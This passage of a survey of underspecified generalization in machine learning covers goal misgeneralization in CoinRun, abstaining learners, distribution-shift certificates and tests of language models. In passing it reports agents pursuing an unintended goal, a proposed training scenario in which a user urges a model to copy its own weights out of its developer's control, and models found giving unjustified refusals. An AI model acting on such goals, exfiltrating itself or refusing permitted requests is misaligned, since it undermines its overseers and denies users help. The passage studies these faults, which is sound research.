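The first term is each head's loss on the labelled data. The second term uses I, the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. The third term discourages solutions such as a head giving every unlabelled input the same label. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the terms.

Suppose the labelled photographs show only single-coloured bicycles, and the unlabelled ones show all four combinations of a red or blue front with a red or blue rear, in equal numbers. A head that classifies by the front and a head that classifies by the rear will agree on every labelled photograph. On the unlabelled ones, their answers are independent, so their mutual information is zero. Simply rewarding disagreement would work less well, because one head could reverse all of the other's answers on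 the unlabelled photographs while relying on the same half of the frame.

A person then labels a few of the inputs on which the heads disagree most, and the program keeps the head that gets the most right. One label is enough for the bicycles, and most of the experiments used 16. The person can also choose a head without new labels, by looking at which part of a familiar picture each head relies on. When Lee and colleagues trained two heads on pictures that paired a digit with a vehicle, one head focused on the digit and the other on the vehicle.

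In their main test, the training photographs showed waterbirds only over water and landbirds only over land. The researchers measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that gave the worst result. Their method scored 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained independently. Using the labels to choose between those two networks raised the score only to 36.0%, so the benefit came mainly from making the heads differ. With four labels, the method also did better than two ways of further training a single network on 128 labels.

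The new method did less well on photographs of celebrities. When researchers tuned each method with labels for the groups it might misclassify, the new method scored 55.0% on the worst group and a rival scored 81.1%. Without those labels, the new method still scored 55.0%, but the rival fell to 40.6%.

The method also needs unlabelled examples of the new cases. An engineer can use it once photographs of half-and-half bicycles exist, but not to prepare for a kind of bicycle that nobody has thought of.

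### CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin without touching monsters or lava. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on randomly generated levels where the coin was always at the right end. Only the coin earned a reward, but "reach the coin" and "go right" led to the same reward on every training level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

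The company Aligned AI, where Armstrong and Gorman worked, later claimed to have solved the problem. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) had an agent explore 50 levels with displaced coins, without reward information. Their program compared images from these levels with the training images and produced two candidate reward functions, one for going right and one for reaching the coin. A person could then look at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and choose the correct one. After the person chose the coin, the agent practised on the new levels for 100,000 steps with that function as its reward. A "prudent" version pursued the average of the two candidates, without a person choosing between them.

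| Agent | Share of 50,000 new levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves or jumps to the right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Prudent, with both candidates | 65.42% |
| Uses the candidate a person chose | 71.70% |

The random agent's score measures how often an agent gets the coin by accident. Standard training added less than 4 percentage points to that score, and the answer to one question raised the gain to about 16 points. The repaired agent also turned back for coins it had passed, which is better evidence that its goal changed than the percentages are.

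The result is hard to assess because the algorithm is proprietary. Unlike the standard agent, the repaired agent had also practised on the new levels, although only for 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million in the original training. It still missed the coin in 28.3% of levels, and the scores don't distinguish between dying and failing to pursue the coin. The experiment is therefore promising, but it covers only one game, in which two candidates were enough.

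### Widening the training set

Langosco and colleagues found a simpler remedy for CoinRun. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at pursuing it in new places. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to learn to find coins anywhere.

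Adding a little variety to the training data does not always correct a wrong generalization. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear. The agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large. The Go program KataGo still had trouble with circular groups of stones after extra training on them.

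Widening the training set doesn't require the system to refuse inputs when it is in use, but someone has to think of the new cases and label them beforehand. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a post, illustrates this with a network that recognises forks. If the training forks have three to five tines, the network may fail on a fork with two or six. The engineers can add such forks to the training set, but people might wonder whether these are really forks. Once the engineers have decided, the training set has a new edge further out.

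The post proposes adding high-stakes decisions to the training of language models. In one example, a user argues that the model should help copy its own weights out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. The author thinks developers are probably already broadening their training in this way, but found little work that tests the effect on such decisions. The 2024 and 2025 papers the post lists mostly concern varied prompts, instructions and preferences. The author also warns that the training could backfire if a model's other training rewarded different goals, because a model that reasoned well might then conclude that it had been wrong about its own goals.

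### Answering only when the candidates agree

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define a kind of learning in which the learner may decline to answer but must be accurate when it does answer. An opponent chooses a rule from a known set of candidates and then presents inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either gives an answer or returns "I don't know", in which case it sees the right answer (sometimes with noise). If any answer is off by more than ε, the whole run fails, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" responses must also stay below a fixed bound.

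In their example, a bar owner wants to predict which groups of customers will fight. One customer starts a fight whenever they are present, unless a certain other customer is there to keep the peace, but the owner doesn't know who either person is. With three customers, Ann, Bob and Cat, there are six candidates, one for each choice of troublemaker and peacemaker. If all the remaining candidates agree about a group, the learner gives that answer. Otherwise, it asks whether the group fought and removes the candidates that were wrong.

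| Group in the bar | What the remaining candidates predict | Learner's response | Outcome | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Bob and Cat | All predict no fight | "No fight" | No fight | 6 |
| Ann and Bob | They disagree | "I don't know" | No fight | 4 |
| Ann and Cat | They disagree | "I don't know" | Fight | 2 |
| Bob and Cat | Both predict no fight | "No fight" | No fight | 2 |

The learner correctly predicts the first and last groups without having seen them. After the third group, it has identified Bob as the peacemaker, but not yet who starts the fights. Each question removes at least one candidate, so a bar with 20 customers needs at most 379 questions. A learner that memorised the result for each group might need more than a million questions.

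This method needs only one question to handle the two bicycle rules, about the first half-and-half frame. But a method that never guesses can need very many questions. Suppose a concept requires some combination of n yes-or-no properties. A learner that says "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but one that must never be wrong can need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions. With 40 properties, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million questions.

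### Conservative concepts

A learner that says "no" when unsure uses a conservative concept, one that covers only cases close to known positives. Suppose a robot must pick berries that are safe to eat, and it can check 40 properties of each. It accepts a berry only if the berry has every property that all the known safe berries share. The first safe berry gives it a list of 40 required properties, and each later safe berry that it wrongly refuses removes at least one from the list. If a berry is safe exactly when it has a certain combination of these properties, the robot never accepts a poisonous berry and wrongly refuses at most 41 safe ones.

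That guarantee fails if safety depends on something the robot can't check, such as the presence of a pesticide. It also matters which concept we make conservative. A conservative concept of "harmless" excludes unfamiliar actions, but a conservative concept of "harm" covers only familiar harms, so a system that used it to avoid harm would permit new kinds.

### Guarantees on arbitrary inputs

The methods of Li and colleagues require someone to supply the right answer after each "I don't know". *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) shows how a classifier can limit its errors on new inputs without labels for them. The method needs a batch of these inputs, which an adversary may choose.

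Their algorithm trains an ordinary classifier, then searches for another rule that matches it on the training inputs but differs from it on many of the test inputs. It refuses to classify any test input on which the two differ, and repeats the search until it finds no more such rules. The search resembles how Lee and colleagues train heads to disagree, but they ask for labels on the disputed inputs instead of refusing them.

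Suppose a vaccine keeps only within some range of temperatures, and the training data show that it keeps at 3 and 5 degrees and spoils at 1 and 8. A learner that assumes the safe temperatures form a single range can answer "keeps" between 3 and 5 and "spoils" below 1 or above 8, and decline to answer for any other temperature. This assumption lets it answer even for 40 degrees, which is far from the data.

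With n training inputs and n test inputs, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets wrong is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

√((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

and so is the share of ordinary inputs that it refuses. Here d is the VC dimension of the set of rules, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For ranges of temperature, d is 2. With δ = 0.01, the limit is about 7.6% for 10,000 inputs and 0.9% for a million.

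The guarantee limits refusals only on inputs from the training distribution. On inputs from another distribution, the share of refusals can be higher by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the share of probability we would have to move to turn one into the other. If their supports don't overlap, the distance is 1, and the classifier may refuse everything. The guarantee also assumes that the right rule belongs to the chosen set and doesn't change between training and testing.

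Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, give each refusal a fixed price α, where a wrong answer costs 1. They point out that refusing every input on which the remaining candidates disagree can mean refusing all of them, even if the distribution hasn't changed. Their method instead chooses refusals to minimise the worst cost that any candidate would allow. The expected cost per input is then at most

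α · TV + (2d/n) · log₂ 3n

where TV is the total variation distance. Suppose that half-and-half frames reach 30% of the market while the other bicycles keep their relative proportions, so TV is 0.3. With α = 0.1, d = 2 and n = 10,000, the limit is about 0.036. A classifier that answered every time could lose 0.3 on the new frames alone.

A system may also refuse some groups of people more often than others. Goldwasser and colleagues mention commercial programs that judged gender from photographs and were highly inaccurate for people with dark skin, probably because the training faces were mostly light-skinned. They recommend collecting better data in such cases, because refusing one group more often also harms that group.

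### How candidates get onto the list

All of these methods start from a limited set of candidates, but an unlimited number would fit the training data. Filan raised this problem with Armstrong using the example of the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps growing. Someone who has always wanted more money in their bank account might want more forever, or might want more only until the blockchain reaches some length it hasn't yet reached, and then want less. Their past behaviour fits both, and the blockchain reaches a new length almost every day.

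Armstrong replied that a system should ignore sudden reversals like this unless something in the person's behaviour suggests one, much as scientists ignore "grue". This is sensible, but it relies on an inductive bias, and Armstrong agreed that the problem is the same as the problem of induction. Without any bias, a learner that never guessed would have to ask about every new input because, as in Wolpert's theorem, it could infer nothing about the rest from the labels it had seen.

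Unlabelled data can also narrow the list of candidates. In one of Armstrong's examples, each training picture shows two zeros or two ones, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could also use any curve of either digit. If the unlabelled pictures combine a zero with a one, the useful candidates are "go by the top" and "go by the bottom". If they mix the left and right halves of digits, other candidates become useful.

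These methods therefore still need a bias, but a weaker one than a method that commits to a single extension. The bias has to put the right rule on the list but doesn't have to rank it first. Armstrong considers this the harder part of the problem, and sees asking a person to choose as a temporary measure for current systems. If no candidate is right, the accuracy guarantees no longer hold. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) treats this as a major limitation of Li and colleagues' framework.

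### When the person has no settled answer

Even a perfect list of candidates is of limited use if the person consulted doesn't know which one is right. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem. The researchers count this as an error only if the designers wanted lines, and the designers might never have considered which they wanted. In that case, if they choose now, they are deciding something their concept had left open, and the system should not treat the choice as a report of what they originally meant.

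When people disagree about a concept, a learner that asks only one of them can miss the disagreement. Suppose one parent classifies bicycles by the colour of the front and the other by the colour of the rear. If the learner asks the first parent about a frame with a red front and a blue rear, the answer "red" eliminates the rear rule. The learner will then classify every later two-coloured bicycle without asking, and never discover that the second parent disagrees. Asking both parents about the same bicycle would reveal the disagreement, but it would require a second question. Both rules would also remain candidates, because no fact about the parents' shared concept favours either one.

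### When refusing is also an action

A program that sorts photographs can set one aside, but a self-driving car that responds to an unfamiliar input by stopping on a motorway has still acted, and stopping may be as harmful as a wrong decision. Kalai and Kanade assign a loss of 1 to a mistake and α to a refusal, so once α reaches 1, refusing is never better than guessing.

Li and colleagues designed their method partly for agents that have to act, and it lets an agent treat its ignorance as a reason to explore. In one example, an agent has to find the cheapest route across a network of paths. It provisionally assumes that an unknown cost is zero, so it tries an unfamiliar route and discovers that the route is cheaper. This works well when a bad route costs only a little extra. An agent that might cause irreversible harm would need the opposite assumption, and would then miss some good options.

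Another possibility is to act in a way that every candidate rates fairly well. Suppose an AI can't tell whether it should produce happy people or videos of happy people. It could maximise the sum of the logarithms of the two quantities, as Armstrong suggests for conflicts of this kind. If a share x of its resources goes to people and the rest to videos, the sum is

log x + log(1 − x)

and is highest at x = 1/2. Half the resources then go to videos that may be worthless, which is the price of not knowing which goal is right. The prudent CoinRun agent made a similar compromise, and got the coin less often than the agent whose goal a person had chosen.

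Compromise fails when the candidates are opposites. If one candidate's score rises with the amount of something and the other's falls by the same amount, their average is the same for every outcome. Armstrong acknowledges this limit and describes conservative combination as a placeholder for a full method.

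## How a proposed extension could be tested

Suppose the engineer and the parents agree to classify half-and-half bicycles by the colour of the front half of the frame. To check that the classifier follows this rule, the engineer could photograph 1,000 of these bicycles and compare its answers with the colours of their front halves. Without an agreed rule, the engineer could record the answers but couldn't tell which were correct.

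Even a perfect score on the 1,000 bicycles would not single out one rule, because the set of checked cases would still be finite and countless rules would fit it. One such rule uses the front half unless the frame has a third colour. The engineer can test three-coloured frames next, but other rules will fit the larger set too.

A test can still distinguish between rival extensions that someone has specified. One frame with a red front and a blue rear distinguishes "go by the front" from "go by the rear", and asking for 68 + 57 distinguishes addition from quus. A version of quus that differs from addition only above 1,000 would give the same answer as addition to 68 + 57, but a different answer to 1,068 + 57. How much a test shows therefore depends on which rivals it could rule out. It also depends on where the right answers come from.

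### When the rule is known in advance

Almost nobody disputes the right answers in arithmetic. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to testing language models. They argue that success on a benchmark of unfamiliar cases only adds another finite set of uses to the record. Unlike a community, which keeps correcting a speaker's mistakes, a benchmark is "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". They propose testing whether a model can form a general rule and keep applying it as the inputs grow.

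One study trained language models to add numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on longer ones. Some models received extra help. One kind of help added numerical features, such as a number's size, to the usual representation of the text, and trained the model to keep track of digits and carries. Another kind marked which digits belonged in the same column.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Extra help | Correct up to that length | Correct 1–2 digits beyond | Correct 3–4 digits beyond |
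|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | None | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Numerical features | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | None | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Numerical features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Column markers | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

Both kinds of help delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Barman and colleagues found the same when they trained small transformers to determine whether every number in a sequence was positive. Transformers that learned to output a running answer after each number handled longer sequences than those trained only on the final answer, but they also failed eventually.

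Kripke's puzzle predicts neither success nor failure, because it applies equally to a person who adds numbers of every length correctly. The collapse, which Barman and colleagues present as what the puzzle predicts, is evidence about these models and how they were trained.

A wrong answer to a long sum may also be a slip, since even people who understand addition make them. In another test, the researchers gave models a procedure for adding one column at a time and asked them to write down every step. As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, accuracy fell from 90% to 39% for Qwen3-32B and from 82% to 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. If a slip were equally likely at every digit, accuracy at 35 digits would be 0.9⁷, or 48%, for Qwen and 0.82⁷, or 25%, for Llama. A constant rate of slips could therefore account for most of Qwen's decline, but not for Llama's fall to 0%.

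At 5 digits, Qwen3-32B got 90 sums right but wrote a correct series of steps for only 24 of them. For 55,900 + 40,560, its steps led to 100,000, but it gave the right answer, 96,460. It had evidently found the sum in some other way, so it did not follow the procedure it was given, though a different method that always gave the right sum would still be addition.

One test of abstraction used 214 pairs of word problems. In one problem, Janet's hens lay 16 eggs a day, of which she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to express her income as (a − b − c)d, then apply its own formula to a second problem with a different story and different numbers. When solving the second problem directly, Qwen3-32B got 91.6% correct and Qwen3-8B got 90.2%. When they used their own formulas, they got 86.9% and 72.0%, a difference that did not show up in the direct scores.

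With numbers of up to 13 digits, the scores for using the formulas fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. Qwen3-32B had the right formula for 191 problems but got only 90 of them right, compared with 181 when the numbers were ordinary. Its errors probably came from the arithmetic, because it did little better (45.3%) when asked to solve the same problems directly with every quantity labelled.

All ten models in the main tests were open models with at most 70 billion parameters. They worked without tools, and the Qwen3 models had extended reasoning switched off. The results are therefore weak evidence about what the strongest current systems can do. They are more useful for designing tests, because they show that a model can give right answers without following the rule it was given.

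### When people are the standard

No formula says which pictures show a cat, so researchers usually compare a classifier's answers with people's. Ordinary pictures are inefficient for this, because good classifiers agree on nearly all of them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, instead construct images on which two classifiers disagree. For classifiers A and B and categories a and b, their program adjusts the pixels of random static to increase

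min{p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a)}

where p_A(a) is the probability that A gives to the image containing an a. The result is high only if A sees an a and no b, while B sees a b and no a. If a front-half classifier gives a bicycle a 95% chance of being red and 5% of being blue, and a rear-half classifier gives it 10% and 90%, the score is 0.9. The researchers looked for images that scored at least 0.75.

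When classifiers label the same image differently, anyone who looks at it must disagree with at least one of them. Golan and colleagues used such images to compare nine models of handwritten digit recognition, showing 30 people 720 of them along with 100 ordinary images. The participants rated how likely each digit was to be present, and could give high ratings to several digits or to none. A second experiment, with 60 people, tested seven models on small photographs.

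Many images made from two ordinary classifiers looked meaningless to people, which counted against both classifiers. The model that best predicted people's ratings of digits had learned what each digit looks like and chose the digit that best explained the image. But standard classifiers predicted people's answers better than this model on the ordinary digits alone, so a test restricted to familiar pictures would have favoured different models. In both experiments, every model predicted a person's ratings less well than the average of the other participants' ratings did.

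The method can't detect a mistake that both classifiers make, because they agree. It also can't produce a right answer when people don't agree on one. If half the participants called the half-and-half bicycle red and half called it blue, the best predictor of their average rating would give each colour 50%. That would accurately summarise their answers, but it wouldn't tell the parents which label to use.

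### Comparing many training runs

If nobody can supply the right answers, an engineer can still train several networks in the same way and see where their answers differ. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new examples from the training distribution. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, a spread that the usual test had not revealed.

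The researchers also trained ten networks to detect a diabetic eye disease, again varying only the random starting values. Accuracy differed more between networks on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test.

A simple epidemic model shows why such models can diverge. Let β be the number of people each infected person infects per day at the start, and D the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, cases grow at a rate of about β − 1/D per day, so we can estimate only this difference from early data.

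| β | D | Early growth per day | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10 days | 0.20 | 30% |
| 0.45 | 4 days | 0.20 | 12% |

When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early cases from a simulated epidemic, they obtained very different forecasts by changing only the initial guess for D. Such disagreement is good evidence that the data did not determine the forecast. But if every run had started from the same guess, the forecasts would have been alike whether or not they were right.

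Agreement between runs can reflect a bias they share. In the bracket experiment, all 60 one-layer networks that Li and colleagues trained with a penalty on large weights followed the counting rule. Someone who compared only those networks might have concluded that the training data determined the rule, although many two-layer networks followed the nesting rule. Varying the architecture as well as the random seed makes this mistake less likely, but different architectures can also share biases.

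### Certificates and alarms

Another approach is to ask whether a classifier can be trusted on a new batch of inputs before anyone labels them. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study learners that receive labelled training examples and unlabelled new inputs. The learner either accepts the batch and returns a classifier, or rejects it. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

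- Soundness: if it accepts, its classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of inputs from the new distribution.
- Completeness: if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

The learner may therefore reject a harmless change. This guarantee concerns the whole batch, unlike the abstention guarantees described earlier, which let a classifier refuse single inputs. However, *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) presents the two approaches as equivalent.

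Soundness depends on an assumption about the right rule, such as that it belongs to a known set. One way to achieve it is to reject any batch with too many inputs on which the rules that fit the training data might disagree. If the candidate rules are "go by the front" and "go by the rear", the learner would accept a batch of single-coloured bicycles but reject a batch in which 30% of the frames were one colour at the front and another at the rear. It would not need any labels to do this.

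A second method scores each half of a frame as 1 if it is red and −1 if it is blue, then compares averages between training and the new batch. If the two colours are equally common in each position, the average for each half is 0 in both, so comparing these averages would not detect the change. But the product of the two halves is always 1 in training and averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in the new batch, so a learner that compared the average products would detect it.

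Neither method can detect a change in the labels themselves. Suppose the new bicycles look just like the old ones, but people have swapped the words "red" and "blue". Completeness requires the learner to accept, and a classifier that was perfect in training will now be wrong every time. Klivans and colleagues handle such cases by adding a term to the guarantee:

λ = the minimum, over the rules in the set, of training error + error on the new inputs

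If the set contains a rule that is correct on both distributions, λ is 0. After the swap, every rule's two errors add up to 1, so λ is 1 and the certificate guarantees nothing. Klivans and colleagues prove that every such learner's guarantee must worsen in proportion to λ. Stavropoulos (2026) adds in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that λ can't generally be estimated without labels for the new inputs.

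Stavropoulos separates the part of the error that can be measured from the part that can't. For a classifier h, the measurable part is the largest value, over all rules f in the set, of

(share of new inputs on which h and f differ) − (training error of f)

The classifier's error on the new inputs is at most this number plus λ. Both bicycle rules have a training error of 0. On every half-and-half frame, h must differ from one of them. If such frames make up 30% of the batch, h differs from at least one rule on 15% or more of the batch, so the measurable part of the bound is at least 0.15 for any h. An engineer can calculate this from unlabelled photographs, and it shows how much the choice between the two rules matters for this batch.

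These guarantees can take a long time to compute. Klivans and colleagues prove that, for some sets of rules, certifying a classifier takes exponentially longer than learning one without a shift. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the efficient methods to some kinds of neural network, again without assumptions about how the new inputs are distributed.

### Searching for patterns nobody intended

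The tests so far start with named rivals or a chosen set of rules. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) look for unintended rules in language models. Developers finetune these models on many separate datasets, each meant to teach some behaviour. If the questions in a dataset share an accidental feature, the model may learn to respond to that feature.

Their search program starts from a written description of a fault, such as contradicting a user who is right. It has a language model write several hundred prompts that combine features such as "asks for a one-word answer" or "uses formal language". A second language model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the fault. The program then favours features from the highest-scoring prompts and repeats the process, usually for 5 to 15 rounds.

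The search found faults in all seven models the researchers tested. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no and then gave 13 as the correct answer. In the search for unjustified refusals, all 75 final prompts produced them in four of the models, but only one did in Claude Opus 4.5. These figures don't estimate how often users would see such faults, because the prompts were selected for causing them. However, the faults did not depend on exact wording, since failure rates generally stayed in the tens of per cent when the researchers reworded the prompts.

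A second program traces a fault to the training data. The researchers applied it to Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its data. About 250 training examples corrected the false premise in questions such as "When did James Watt invent the aeroplane?" Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the model replied that Franklin had not invented it. The examples fitted two rules, "reject false claims about inventions" and "reject claims about inventions", and the model had partly learned the second.

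Murray and colleagues then tested this explanation by changing the training data. Models trained with fewer of these examples, or with added examples of accepting true claims, rejected fewer true claims, and all of them still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation between the fault and the data, though the researchers did not repeat the later stages of training.

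The search still needs a standard, because someone has to describe the fault and a language model has to recognise it. An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret. The program found few cases in which models used mathematics inappropriately, and the researchers could not tell whether such cases were rare or the search was weak. Some behaviour on rare inputs may be impractical to find by testing.

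### Whether inspecting the mechanism helps

If we knew how a network worked, we might be able to predict its answers without trying every input. A machine that adds one column at a time has only 200 possible inputs in each column, since each of the two digits has ten possible values and the carry is 0 or 1. An engineer who checks all 200, and confirms that the machine repeats the same step in every column, has shown that it correctly adds numbers of any length its memory can hold. Kripke's sceptic could reinterpret the engineer's description of the machine, but the engineer can predict the next sum without answering the sceptic.

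Trained networks rarely have such a simple description, so researchers look for partial clues. In a transformer, attention heads determine how strongly the network draws on each symbol of the input. Li and colleagues looked for heads that distinguished the places in a string where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point. Networks in which a head did this on familiar strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. The researchers could therefore predict how a network would extend its concept by examining its attention heads on familiar strings.

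The heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier symbols, networks with one type of head became worse at following the nesting rule, but networks with another type became better. On familiar strings, the same change reduced accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points on average. A quarter of the heads of the second type also switched to a different pattern on unfamiliar strings. An explanation that fits a component on familiar inputs may therefore be wrong on others, as with the probes discussed earlier.

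*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use a language model's internal mechanisms to predict whether it will answer correctly. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two amounts. Using familiar prompts, the researchers locate the part of the model's internal state that carries the intermediate results. They then run the model on a new prompt, such as one with a lira sign instead of a dollar sign, and copy that part of the resulting state into the model while it processes familiar prompts. If the copied state reliably makes the model give the same answer it gave to the new prompt, the model is probably still using the method that worked on familiar prompts.

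Across five tasks, this improved the average score for predicting correctness by 13.84% over earlier methods. But the researchers already knew the right method for the task and assumed it remained right for the new prompts. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures on unfamiliar data as a significant challenge for such work.

Even with a complete account of how the bicycle classifier labels a half-and-half frame, the engineer could not say whether the label was a mistake without knowing which rule the parents had chosen.
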